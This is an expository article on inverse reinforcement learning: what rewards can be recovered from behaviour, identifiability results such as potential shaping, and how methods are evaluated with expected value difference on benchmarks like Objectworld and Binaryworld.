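# Evaluating inverse reinforcement learning methods and the rewards they recover

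## What inverse reinforcement learning infers and what counts as success

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each action an agent might take, or each situation it might reach, with higher numbers for more desirable ones. In ordinary reinforcement learning (RL), a designer writes the reward function, and an algorithm searches, largely by trial and error, for behaviour that earns as much reward as possible. IRL starts with the behaviour, which may come from a person, an animal or another program, and looks for a reward function that would explain it.

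IRL is of interest partly because rewards are hard to write by hand. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a car joining a congested freeway. A designer might award +1 for an action that brings the merging car's speed closer to that of the nearest car in the lane, and −1 for an action that widens the difference. This reward leaves out the gaps to the cars in front and behind, and the designer has to balance every added term against the others. IRL tries to infer that balance from recordings of people merging, which already exist.

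### The decision problem and its inverse

Someone who drives to work every morning chooses a road at each junction. The *state* is everything that bears on the next choice, such as which junction the driver has reached and how heavy the traffic is. The *actions* are the roads leading out of that junction. The *transition dynamics* give the probability of each possible next state after each action. For example, the ring road usually leads to the next junction in five minutes, but occasionally it leads into a jam. The driver's *policy*, π(a|s), gives the probability of choosing each action a in each state s. The *reward*, R(s, a, s′), scores a single step from state s, by action a, to state s′. For this driver, it might be minus the number of minutes the step took, with a further penalty for any toll.

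The *return* is the sum of the rewards over the whole trip, with later rewards usually shrunk by a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1:

return = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, three stretches of road that take 5, 10 and 2 minutes give a return of −5 − 0.9 × 10 − 0.81 × 2 = −15.62. With γ close to 1, a jam near the office counts almost as much as a jam outside the front door. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return. The *value* of a state is the expected return from that state onwards under a given policy. The *Q-value* of an action is the expected return from taking that action first and following the policy afterwards. A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, dynamics, a reward, a discount factor and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

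Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, posed IRL as the problem of extracting a reward function "given observed, optimal behavior", and treated three versions of it. In the first two, the observer knows the whole policy, first for a finite list of states and then for a state space that may be infinite. In the third, which they regarded as more realistic, the observer has only a finite set of recorded trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. Most later work takes up this third version. The recordings are called *demonstrations*, the agent that produced them is the *expert*, and the output is the *learned reward*. The early methods also assumed that the observer knows the transition dynamics. According to *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020), usually only the states, the actions and the discount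 factor are now known exactly, and the learner has to find out the rest by acting in the environment.

"Optimal" has an exact meaning here. For a reward that depends only on the state, Oh, in the lecture *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives Ng and Russell's condition from the definition of an optimal policy. Write P(s′|s, a) for the dynamics and V for the value of each state when the expert's policy π is followed under the candidate reward. The candidate explains the behaviour if, for every state s and every action a,

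Σ P(s′|s, π(s)) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′|s, a) V(s′),

where both sums run over the possible next states s′. At every junction, in other words, the road the driver takes leads on average to places at least as good as any other road would. Many different rewards satisfy this for the same behaviour, including one that is zero everywhere, so every IRL method needs some further rule for choosing among them.

The condition also assumes that the expert is perfect, but real drivers miss turns. Much of the variety among IRL methods comes from how they choose one reward out of many and how much expert error they tolerate.

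### The families of methods

Most IRL methods start with a guess at the reward and refine it in a loop. In each iteration, the algorithm finds a policy that does well under the current reward, compares that policy's behaviour with the demonstrations, and adjusts the reward to reduce the difference.

In feature matching, the reward is a weighted sum of *features* that the designer chooses in advance, such as minutes, tolls and left turns. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, look for a policy whose expected total of each feature is about the same as the expert's. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed maximum-entropy IRL for modelling road navigation. They model the expert as choosing routes noisily, with a probability that rises exponentially with a route's total reward, and pick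 the weights that make the recorded routes most likely. Bayesian IRL represents uncertainty about the reward as a probability distribution over rewards. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, infer this distribution by combining prior knowledge with the evidence of the expert's actions.

Adversarial imitation replaces the comparison step with a classifier, the *discriminator*, which is trained to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the policy's while the policy is trained to make the two indistinguishable. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) introduced a version called GAIL, which produces only a policy. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) introduced AIRL, which uses the same adversarial training but gives the discriminator a special form so that a reward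 can be extracted from it after training. Fu, Luo and Levine point out that this is not possible with GAIL, because a fully trained GAIL discriminator outputs 0.5 for every state and action.

Inverse Q-learning avoids adversarial training. *IQ-Learn* (Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) trains a single Q-function and computes both a policy and a reward from it. The policy picks actions with probability proportional to the exponential of their Q-values, and the reward for an action is its Q-value minus the discounted value of the next state.

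Behavioural cloning (BC) fits a policy to the demonstrations by supervised learning, predicting the expert's action from the state. Its known weakness is that small mistakes carry the policy into states the expert never visited, where it makes larger ones. BC infers no reward, so it is not an IRL method, but it belongs in any comparison as the control. If an IRL method copies the expert no better than BC does, the inferred reward has not improved the copying, though it may still be useful for other purposes.

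Across these families, results can come from an *in-loop policy* or a *retrained policy*, and publications often leave the distinction implicit. The in-loop policy trains alongside the reward while the method runs. A retrained policy starts from random weights after the reward has stopped changing and learns only from that reward. Because an in-loop policy learned from a sequence of provisional rewards, each correcting what the policy was doing at the time, its success is only indirect evidence about the final reward, and retraining can still fail. There is usually no reason to retrain with GAIL or BC, because neither is meant to produce a reward.

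### Three standards of success

Suppose an IRL method infers a reward from a year of the commuter's mornings. Saying that the method worked could mean at least three things, and one can be true while another is false.

#### The policy behaves like the expert

This is the least demanding standard, and it may be enough for someone who wants one robot to do one job in one place. A method can meet it without finding the right reward. Abbeel and Ng acknowledge that their algorithm may never recover the expert's reward, yet its policy performs close to the expert's as measured by that unknown reward.

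The argument is short, and Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, set it out. Let the true reward be a weighted sum of features, with a weight vector w of length at most 1. The return of any policy is then w · μ, where μ is the vector of expected discounted feature totals under that policy. If the learner's μ lies within a distance ε of the expert's, the two returns differ by at most ε, and this holds for every permitted w. So a robot can match the commuter on minutes, tolls and left turns without anyone finding out which of the three the commuter cares about. (The guarantee does depend on the designer having listed the right features. If the commuter is really avoiding potholes and potholes are not on the list, it says nothing.)

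Ho and Ermon go further and question why one should learn a reward at all, since doing so can take a lot of computation and still doesn't directly specify how to act. They argue that the learner's real goal is often to act as the expert does, and that researchers judge many IRL algorithms by the actions their rewards lead to. This objection seems right for the builder with one fixed job, who could reasonably use GAIL or BC instead. IRL has to be justified by one of the other two standards.

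Arora and Doshi prefer to judge whether a learned policy behaves like the expert's by comparing the values of the two policies under the true reward. The more obvious measure is the share of states in which the learned policy picks the expert's action, but they object that a difference in just one state can matter enormously if the task depends on it. For example, a driver who copies every choice except the motorway exit scores very well on that measure but does not get to work. A policy's *regret* is the return it loses relative to the best available policy, also under the true reward.

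#### The learned reward agrees with the true one

A scientist who wants to explain behaviour needs the recovered reward to be correct. A policy that reproduces a bee's flight exactly is of limited use here if the reward behind it is not what the bee is optimising. Ng and Russell listed two uses for inverse reinforcement learning, discovering what a natural system is optimising and learning skilled behaviour. Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) give bee foraging and birdsong as examples of the first. Ramachandran and Amir also treat knowledge of the reward as a possible goal in itself, for instance when the aim is to find out someone's preferences.

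Agreement between two rewards is hard to measure. Doubling every number in a reward leaves the best route to work unchanged, but subtracting one version from the other would give a large difference. Conversely, Arora and Doshi note that two rewards can be similar except on a few state-action pairs and still produce considerably different behaviour. A useful *reward distance* therefore has to ignore differences that cannot affect behaviour while capturing those that can.

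#### The learned reward produces good behaviour after a change

Someone who wants to carry an objective into a new setting needs a reward that still leads to sensible behaviour there, for example when a bridge closes or the learner is a lorry that cannot use half the roads. A policy that has only memorised turnings is little help in such cases. Gammelli and colleagues contrast a behavioural cloning (BC) system that has learned to turn right at a particular intersection with an IRL system that has learned a preference for faster roads and fewer stop signs; the IRL system can plan through streets the expert never drove. They add that a policy optimal for the expert may be wrong for a learner with a different body or capabilities, even in the same place.

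The traditional case for IRL over direct imitation is that a reward is the most succinct and transferable definition of a task. The McGill slides call this a presupposition of the approach, which seems right, since whether any particular learned reward transfers has to be tested.

Gleave and colleagues give a small example that separates this standard from the first. An agent can reach one of three states, and the user prefers A to B and B to C. The learned reward ranks the states A, C, B. In the original environment the agent goes to A, as the user wants, so watching it there would not reveal the mistake. If A becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the user's last choice.

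In principle, a learned reward that matched the true one, up to differences that never affect behaviour, would meet all three standards, provided that the RL algorithm used with it worked. But meeting one of the standards does not imply such a match. Good imitation does not determine the ordering of B and C, and good behaviour after one change (a closed bridge) is only weak evidence about behaviour after a different one (a new toll).

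More than one standard applies to some uses. A self-driving car that models nearby drivers in order to merge mostly has to predict what they will do next, which is imitation. But it will also encounter road layouts missing from its data, where its predictions depend on transfer, which may not have been tested.

### Why most tests hide a known reward

None of the three standards is easy to check on the people whose rewards IRL was invented to infer. The commuter's true reward function is unknown, so we cannot calculate a policy's regret under it or the distance between it and a learned reward. Arora and Doshi concede that their preferred value comparison needs the true reward, so it can be used only while a method is being developed. Gleave and colleagues also observe that learned rewards can rarely be compared with a true reward outside benchmarks.

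Researchers get around this by testing IRL methods in cases where they already know the reward. They take a simulated environment that comes with a reward function, train an agent on that reward by RL until it performs well, and record its behaviour. This agent is called a *synthetic expert*. They then give the IRL method the recordings and access to the environment, but not the reward, and examine what it recovers. Fu and colleagues describe this procedure for AIRL, where they hide the true reward from the algorithm to imitate a situation in which an engineer would rather not write a reward function.

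After learning ends, the experimenter can use the hidden reward to measure success by each standard. For imitation, the experimenter runs the in-loop policy and adds up the hidden reward it collects, often rescaling the total so that a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 1 (the *normalised return*). For agreement, the experimenter compares the learned reward function directly with the hidden one. To check behaviour after a change, the experimenter runs a *transfer test*, which involves freezing the learned reward, altering the environment, training a new policy there on the frozen reward, and scoring that policy by the hidden reward.

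Tests with synthetic experts are less realistic than tests on human behaviour. A synthetic expert comes close to satisfying the assumption of optimal behaviour because RL trained it to optimise a function that somebody had already managed to write down. Ziebart and colleagues used records of real driving, which they describe as inherently noisy and imperfect. Because synthetic experts provide such favourable conditions, failing to recover a planted reward from one is strong evidence against a method, but a method that succeeds may still do badly with people.

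For human data with no known reward, Arora and Doshi mention a simpler check, which is to hold back some of the demonstrations and see whether the learned policy predicts the actions in them. This works on any recording, including a real commuter's, but it mainly tests whether a method meets the first standard.

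## What behaviour can and cannot reveal about a reward, in theory

Even if a learned reward predicts every held-out choice the commuter makes, a second reward with quite different values may predict the same choices equally well, and further recordings might never distinguish the two. Researchers then call the reward *partially identifiable*. The theory of identifiability describes which differences between rewards even unlimited demonstrations cannot reveal. An evaluator needs it to tell a method's failures from the limits of the problem.

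### Rewards that fit any demonstration

A reward that is zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, since every policy then has a return of zero. Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, conclude that finding one compatible reward is trivial. Excluding the zero reward doesn't help much. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, mention a reward that gives 0 for the expert's action and −1 for any other, which makes the expert optimal but only restates the expert's behaviour.

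Maximum-entropy models, which assume a noisy expert, exclude the zero reward unless the expert acts at random, but they have another trivial solution. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that the reward log π(a|s), the logarithm of the probability with which the expert takes each action, reproduces the expert's policy exactly. Behavioural cloning estimates this quantity directly. So a perfect fit to behaviour does not, on its own, show that a method has found what the expert wants.

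### Changes to a reward that leave behaviour alone

The best-known invisible change is *potential shaping*. As Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, recount, Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that it preserves the optimal policies whatever the dynamics. Choose any function Φ, the potential, that gives a number to each state, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from s to s′. Over a whole trip, the discounted additions come to

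[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The +γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and later terms cancel in the same way. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, provided that the potential is zero wherever a trip can end. If trips never end, discounting shrinks the leftover term to zero. The starting state does not depend on the policy, so the return of every policy from that state changes by the same amount.

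The effect on individual rewards can be drastic. With γ = 0.9, the commuter's stretches of 5, 10 and 2 minutes gave a return of −15.62. If home has a potential of 10, the first junction −20, the second junction 5 and the office 0, the three rewards change from −5, −10 and −2 to −33, +14.5 and −7, so the slowest stretch now has a positive reward. But the return falls by exactly 10, to −25.62. The return for a direct road that takes 12 minutes also falls by 10, from −12 to −22, so the direct road is still better by 3.62.

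Multiplying every reward by the same positive number also preserves the ranking of policies. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, add a less familiar change, which they call S′-redistribution. When an action can lead to several next states, only its expected reward affects the value of taking it, so the rewards for those states can change as long as the expected reward stays the same. Suppose the ring road takes 5 minutes when clear and 25 when jammed, it jams one day in ten, and the reward is minus the travel time in minutes. The expected reward is −7. Policies would be ranked the same way if the reward were −7 in both cases, or if it were −33.75 for a clear road and +233.75 for a jam.

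Skalse and Abate prove that, for fixed dynamics and a fixed discount factor, two rewards rank all policies in the same order if and only if some combination of shaping, positive rescaling and redistribution turns one into the other.

### What an expert's choices can settle

How much of this ranking of policies an observer can recover depends on how the expert chooses. An optimal expert's choice shows that an action was at least as good as the others, but not how much better it was. According to Skalse and Abate, the observer can pick any value function and build a compatible reward, as long as the optimal actions achieve those values and all other actions fall short. Such rewards have the same best policy but may rank the other policies differently.

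No algorithm can always recover a reward's ranking of policies from optimal actions alone. Skalse (2025) gives a counting argument for this in the doctoral thesis *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A finite world has finitely many patterns of optimal actions but infinitely many possible rankings of policies, so some rewards with different rankings must share a pattern. The exception is a world with one state and two actions. An expert who always breaks ties the same way reveals even less, because the observer cannot tell whether the actions the expert never takes are equally good or worse.

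A noisy expert's behaviour reveals more about the reward than an optimal expert's, because how often the noisy expert makes a mistake depends on how much worse that choice is. In the maximum-entropy model, if the commuter takes the ring road three times as often as the bridge, the ring road's Q-value is higher by ln 3 (about 1.1) times a *temperature* that measures how noisy the choices are. These Q-values include a bonus for varied behaviour. Skalse and Abate show that such a policy determines the reward up to shaping and redistribution, which is enough to rank every policy correctly in the same environment. An evaluator can therefore fairly expect a method to rank policies correctly when its demonstrations come from this model, but only to identify the best policy when they come from an optimal expert.

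In this model, the scale of the reward is determined only because the temperature is assumed to be known. Doubling both the reward and the temperature leaves the choice probabilities unchanged.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, count what remains open when the reward depends only on the state and the action. A town with 100 junctions and four roads out of each has 400 unknown rewards. The policy supplies 300 independent numbers, since the four probabilities at a junction must sum to 1. The other 100 are the values of the junctions, which the observer can choose freely. For any choice of v, the reward

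R(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s, a) v(s′),

where λ is the temperature, produces exactly the observed policy. Setting v to zero and λ to 1 gives the log-probability reward again.

All of this assumes unlimited data from an expert who chooses as the model assumes, which people often do not. Recordings also don't show what the expert would do in places they never go. Skalse and colleagues find that this matters little for a maximum-entropy expert, who eventually tries everything reachable. An optimal expert may never visit most places, and their behaviour barely constrains the reward there. The reward only has to make leaving the expert's route no better than staying on it.

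### Watching the same agent under different conditions

A shaped reward is guaranteed to lead to the same behaviour as the original only at the discount factor used to construct it. Suppose the commuter's discount factor falls from 0.9 to 0.5, while the shaped rewards on the route with three stretches stay at −33, +14.5 and −7. Under the original reward, that route now has a return of −10.5 and beats the direct road's −12. Under the shaped reward, it has a return of −27.5 and loses to the direct road's −22. An observer who watched the commuter at both discount factors could therefore tell the two rewards apart.

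Cao and colleagues prove that if two maximum-entropy experts share a reward but differ in their discount factors or dynamics, their two policies usually determine that reward up to an added constant. In the town of 100 junctions, the two policies give 400 linear equations for 200 unknown values, 100 for each expert. The equations can still fail to determine the values if the two settings are too alike. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states that identification fails if shaping the reward differently in the two settings can produce the same result.

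Cao and colleagues also warn that if the equations nearly fail, small errors in the estimated policies become large errors in the reward. Two nearly identical towns would therefore satisfy the theorem but be little use in practice.

The leftover constant is harmless if the task never ends, but it can change which policy is best if a policy can affect how long an episode lasts. For example, adding 20 to the reward for every stretch of the commute would favour routes with more junctions.

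Deadlines can provide some of the same variation. Cao and colleagues show that when a task ends at a fixed time, the way one agent's behaviour changes as the end approaches can identify the reward up to a constant. This requires a known final reward, a reward for each step that does not change over time, and actions that lead to sufficiently varied patterns of visits.

### Estimating every compatible reward

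Most demonstrations come from a single setting. One response is to stop choosing a reward and estimate the whole *feasible set*, meaning all rewards under which the expert is optimal. Lazzati and colleagues credit Metelli and colleagues with recasting IRL in this way in 2021. Zhao and colleagues write the set as a formula for tasks with a fixed number of steps and no discounting. Leaving out the index for the step, it is

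R(s, a) = V(s) − Σ P(s′|s, a) V(s′) − A(s, a) × [1 if the expert never takes a in s, otherwise 0].

Here V is any value function, taken at the present step outside the sum and at the next step inside it, and A is any non-negative penalty for departing from the expert's actions. Setting both to zero gives the zero reward, and setting V to zero and A to 1 gives the transcript reward of 0 and −1.

The 2021 definition requires the expert to be optimal in every state, including states the expert never visits. Lazzati and colleagues object that a fixed set of recordings cannot support this requirement, so they require only that the expert achieve the highest possible total return. Whether a reward qualifies may still depend on parts of the environment that the data don't cover. They therefore estimate an inner set of rewards that are compatible with every version of the dynamics consistent with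 the data, and an outer set of rewards that are compatible with at least one version. With high probability, one of their algorithms produces an inner set that contains only compatible rewards and an outer set that contains all of them.

An evaluator can accept a proposed reward if it is in the inner set, reject it if it is outside the outer set, and collect more data otherwise. But the zero reward is in the inner set, so passing this check is only weak evidence that a reward is correct.

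Judging an estimated set of rewards requires a measure of its distance from the true set. Zhao and colleagues define a distance between two rewards, d^π. They follow a policy π, compute the value of each state under both rewards, and, for each step, average the absolute difference over the states that π visits. The largest of these averages is d^π. A stricter version, d^all, is the largest d^π over all policies. Metelli and colleagues use a measure that requires close agreement at every state and action, including states that no policy can reach. This suits a simulator that can start in any state.

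Zhao and colleagues compare two sets of rewards by pairing the rewards that the true and estimated formulas produce from the same V and A, and they report the largest d^π over all pairs. The pairing is essential because shaping or rescaling a reward can change d^π.

They contrast this with a measure by Lindner and colleagues, which compares the true and estimated IRL problems rather than the rewards directly. They object that it does not properly account for errors in the estimated dynamics, and they prove that Lindner's measure can be 0, apparently perfect recovery, when the distance based on d^all is 1. A simple example shows how errors in the dynamics can cause this. Suppose the only road out of a junction leads to a place with V = 1, but the estimated dynamics send it to a place with V = 0. A measure based only on choices would show no error, because there is only one road to choose.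 But the formula subtracts the value of the next place, so the estimated reward for that road is off by 1.

Zhao and colleagues show that planning with the estimated reward gives nearly optimal behaviour if d^π is small for some nearly optimal policy and the estimate never exceeds the true reward. Without the second condition, the planner could choose an unexplored road because its reward was overestimated.

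### Fixing a normalisation first

Alternatively, the user can state in advance which of the compatible rewards they want. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* takes this approach with a method called GenPQR. The user fixes the average reward in each state under some reference choice of actions. For instance, they might specify that waiting at the kerb always earns zero. Exactly one reward in the maximum-entropy model then fits both the policy and this constraint.

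GenPQR finds the normalised reward in two stages. It first estimates log π(a|s) with an ordinary classifier. It then uses regression to estimate the long-run value of following the reference actions, with the log-probabilities minus the declared averages as the rewards. To get the normalised reward, it subtracts each state's average Q-value from the Q-values and adds back the declared average.

Now that the target is unique, bounding the error makes sense. The bound adds the error in the Q-values to the error in the log-probabilities, with the log-probability error multiplied by a factor that grows like 1/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99 this factor is 100 even when the data cover the reference actions perfectly, and it is larger when the expert rarely takes those actions.

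Simulated experiments support the concern about rare actions. An earlier method, DeepPQR, learns its values from a single reference action. As the number of available actions rose from 5 to 40, recordings of that action fell from about 6,400 to 800, and DeepPQR's mean squared error rose above 4. GenPQR learns from all actions, and its error stayed below 0.5. These errors are a fair measure of accuracy because the reference action in the simulator does earn zero reward. If waiting at the kerb annoys the commuter, GenPQR will converge on the wrong reward, however much data it has.

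### What an evaluation can fairly ask for

Without some such normalisation, the raw difference between a learned reward and the true one is almost meaningless. It can be large between equivalent rewards, as the doubled reward showed, and tiny between opposed ones. Skalse and Abate point out that multiplying a reward by a very small number, such as 0.001, and by its negative gives two rewards that are almost equal numerically but rank all policies in opposite orders. Reward distances such as EPIC and STARC therefore remove harmless differences before comparing rewards.

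Good behaviour in the original environment is a better-defined target, but a weak test of the reward. The GenPQR paper proves that, if the dynamics and discount factor are unchanged, the log-probability reward and the normalised reward give exactly the same differences in value between policies. A new policy trained on the log-probability reward in the same environment could therefore do very well, even though that reward is just the log-probabilities from behavioural cloning (BC).

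A reward that matches behaviour in one environment is also not guaranteed to be right in another. The earlier reward of −33.75 for a clear ring road and +233.75 for a jam is indistinguishable from the true one while jams happen one day in ten. If roadworks raise that to one day in two, the expected value of the true reward falls to −15, while that of the other reward rises to +100. More generally, Skalse proves that whenever the dynamics change, one can pick any expected value and find a reward that fits the old environment perfectly but has that value in the new one. Any change of discount factor also removes the guarantee that a matching reward is right, unless the agent's actions have no effect on where it goes.

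These are worst cases, and the impostor is a strange reward that a sensible method might never output. The result for changed dynamics also relies on rewards that depend on the next state, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. Restricting rewards to states and actions rules out redistribution, but it does not make transfer safe. The formula from Cao and colleagues contains the old transition probabilities, so its v terms may no longer cancel once the roads change. Zhao and colleagues prove transfer guarantees for sufficiently similar environments, but these cover how accurately the set of compatible rewards carries over, not which member of the set is the expert's.

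## Expected value difference in small worlds with a known reward

Equivalent rewards can look very different, so many experimenters judge a learned reward by the behaviour it leads to. In a world small enough to solve exactly, they can do this without training a new agent. They calculate the *expected value difference* (EVD), which is how much a planner would lose by using the learned reward in place of the hidden true one.

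Write R for the true reward, π* for the best policy under R, and π̂ for the best policy under the learned reward. Then

EVD = E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) | π*] − E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) | π̂],

where each E averages over starting states and over chance events along the way. The true reward scores both policies, and the learned reward matters only through the choice of π̂.

To get π̂, the experimenter runs a planning algorithm such as value iteration on the learned reward. Value iteration repeatedly recomputes the value of every state from the values of the states that can follow it, until the values barely change. The experimenter then calculates the return of π̂ under the true reward and subtracts it from the return of π* to get the EVD. An EVD of 0 means that π̂ achieves the same return as π* under the true reward.

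Later papers usually credit expected value difference (EVD) to *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2011), but similar measures existed earlier. Abbeel and Ng tracked the gap between the learner's and the expert's feature totals. Ramachandran and Amir used a *reward loss*, the numerical distance between the true and learned rewards, and a *policy loss*, the distance between the state values of the best policy and the learned policy under the true reward. EVD is essentially policy loss averaged over starting states.

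### A choice between three routes

Suppose the commuter chooses once between routes A, B and C, and two IRL methods each produce a reward. The correlation in the table is the Pearson correlation, which is 1 if two lists of numbers rise and fall in exact proportion.

| Reward | A | B | C | Correlation with true reward | EVD | EVD with A closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
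| First learned | 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 0.93 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Second learned | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | −0.14 | 0 | 0.8 |

The first learned reward is nearly right, but it swaps the top two routes, so a planner using it takes B and loses 0.2. The second is badly wrong about B and C, but it correctly ranks A first, so its EVD is 0. If route A closes, the first reward leads the planner to B, now the best route, and the planner loses nothing. The second leads it to C, with a loss of 0.8, the largest possible.

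Expected value difference (EVD) measures how much expected true reward is lost in one particular world by following the policy that is optimal under the learned reward. It doesn't depend on how the learned reward ranks the other policies, so an experimenter who wants to reuse the reward elsewhere should also compute EVD in worlds that offer different options.

### Objectworld

Levine and colleagues introduced a test world called Objectworld for this purpose. It is an N × N grid in which each cell is a state. The agent can step in any of four directions or stay put. Each action has a 30% chance of moving the agent in a different random direction instead.

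Coloured objects lie in random cells. Each object has an inner colour and an outer colour, both from a palette of C colours, and only two of the outer colours affect the reward:

- A cell within 3 cells of outer colour 1 and also within 2 cells of outer colour 2 has a positive reward (+1 in later papers).
- A cell within 3 cells of outer colour 1 but not within 2 cells of outer colour 2 has a negative reward (−1).
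- Every other cell has a reward of 0.

All the inner colours, and any further outer colours, are distractors. The IRL method's input doesn't indicate which colours matter. With C colours on an N × N grid, the method receives 2C distances for each cell, one to the nearest object of each inner colour and one to the nearest object of each outer colour. Another version uses 2CN yes-or-no features, which record whether each distance is below 1, below 2, and so on up to N. On a 32 × 32 grid, two colours give 4 distances or 128 yes-or-no features, and twelve colours give 24 or 768.

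The rule is hard for methods that add up weighted features. Being near colour 1 lowers the reward by 1 when colour 2 is far away, so a weighted sum needs a weight of −1 on "near colour 1". Being near colour 2 alone changes nothing, so "near colour 2" needs a weight of 0. The sum for a cell near both is then −1, when it should be +1. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that they chose their tests to be hard for such methods, and that older methods should do about as well as theirs if given features whose weighted sum equals the reward.

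### Gridworlds, a highway and Binaryworld

Plain gridworlds are simpler. *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu, 2025) uses one with 10 × 10 cells and four rewarding goals, and another with 15 × 15 cells and six goals. The other cells have no reward, so the main difficulty is working out where the expert is heading.

The highway simulator has three lanes of traffic moving at a constant speed. The agent can change lanes and drive at up to four times that speed. The other vehicles are cars or motorcycles, and either civilian or police. In the main task, the agent should drive as fast as possible, but at no more than double the speed of traffic when within two car lengths of a police vehicle. This reward is also nonlinear, because the value of speed depends on whether police are nearby. The highway test grew out of an earlier paper by the same researchers,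 *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2010). Its videos show learned policies on a stretch of road that was not in the training data.

Binaryworld, which Wulfmeier and colleagues introduced in 2015, is harder for methods that assume similar places have similar rewards. Every cell is randomly red or blue. A cell's reward depends on the 3 × 3 block around it: +1 if exactly four of the nine cells are blue, −1 if exactly five are, and 0 otherwise. The features are the colours of these nine cells. Repainting one cell can change a reward from +1 to −1, while two blocks that differ in every cell can both have a reward of 0. If red and blue are equally likely, about a quarter of cells have a reward of +1 and another quarter −1, so a method can't do well by ignoring these cells.

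### Results, and the test in fresh worlds

Levine and colleagues proposed GPIRL, which models the reward with a Gaussian process, a flexible way of fitting curves that here assumes cells with similar features have similar rewards. GPIRL also learns how much each feature matters. They compared it with maximum-entropy IRL, which models the reward as a weighted sum of features, and with their earlier method FIRL, which builds new features from logical combinations of the old ones but assumes that the expert never errs.

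They computed EVD in the world where the demonstrations took place and in four newly generated worlds, and repeated each test eight times. A new Objectworld has the same size, number of colours and reward rule, but the objects are in different places. The learned reward can be tested in a new world only if it is a function of the features, since a list of rewards for each cell is useless on a new map.

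On a 32 × 32 grid with two colours, GPIRL's rewards consistently performed as well as the true reward once it had 16 or more demonstrations. Each demonstration was 8 steps long, so 16 of them cover at most an eighth of the 1,024 cells. Maximum-entropy IRL and FIRL improved with more data but still performed worse than GPIRL. With 32 demonstrations, GPIRL also continued to perform well when the number of colours rose to twelve.

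The highway results are a better argument for testing in fresh worlds. With yes-or-no features, GPIRL was only modestly better than the older methods on the original road, but much better on new roads. An experimenter who scored only the original road would have concluded that the methods were about equally good. The older methods had found rewards that worked on that road without depending on the right features, much like the second learned reward in the table.

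One reason to discount GPIRL's lead is that the synthetic demonstrations came from a noisy expert who followed the maximum-entropy model exactly, and both GPIRL and maximum-entropy IRL assume that model. FIRL does not, and it learned an overly complicated reward that made the expert's random mistakes optimal. FIRL therefore did worse partly because its assumptions didn't match the simulated expert. However, Levine and colleagues also ran the highway task with human drivers, and GPIRL did about as well from the human demonstrations as from the synthetic ones.

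Jin, Damianou and colleagues (2015), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process*, stacked a second Gaussian process on the first so that their method can rearrange the features before fitting a reward to them. In Objectworld it had a lower EVD than GPIRL in both the original and the new worlds, and the gap grew with more demonstrations. In Binaryworld both methods did acceptably in the original world, but the deeper model did much better in new ones. This fits the design of Binaryworld, where GPIRL could learn the rewards of the blocks it had seen, but its assumption that similar features have similar rewards was wrong for new blocks. For the highway, Jin and colleagues also reported how often each policy broke the speed rule near police. This is useful because speeding past a police car and driving slowly on an empty road could produce the same EVD.

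Objectworld is still in use fifteen years later. Rusu, Praturu and colleagues used it in *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (October 2026) to test a reward that falls with the distance between a cell's features and a learned ideal point, measured in curved (hyperbolic) space. They used a 32 × 32 grid with 50 objects, four held-out worlds and 16 repeats. Their two hyperbolic versions had lower EVD than maximum-entropy IRL, a neural-network reward and a version with ordinary distance. The more strongly curved version did best as demonstrations increased, in both the original and new worlds. It also did best when they varied the number of objects and the grid became crowded.

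This reward changes smoothly with the features, so it can't reproduce the three flat levels of the true one. EVD does not penalise that as long as the resulting policy is good. Rusu and colleagues did not include GPIRL in the comparison, so their result doesn't show that performance on Objectworld has improved since 2011.

### Why scores from different papers rarely compare

EVD is in units of reward, so doubling every true reward doubles it. It also depends heavily on the discount factor. If a policy falls short of the best one by 0.1 at every step, the total shortfall is 0.1/(1 − γ), which is 1 at γ = 0.9 and 10 at γ = 0.99. Dividing EVD by the difference in return between the expert and a random policy, as the normalised return does, would remove the effect of the reward's units. The papers on Objectworld mostly report EVD without normalising it.

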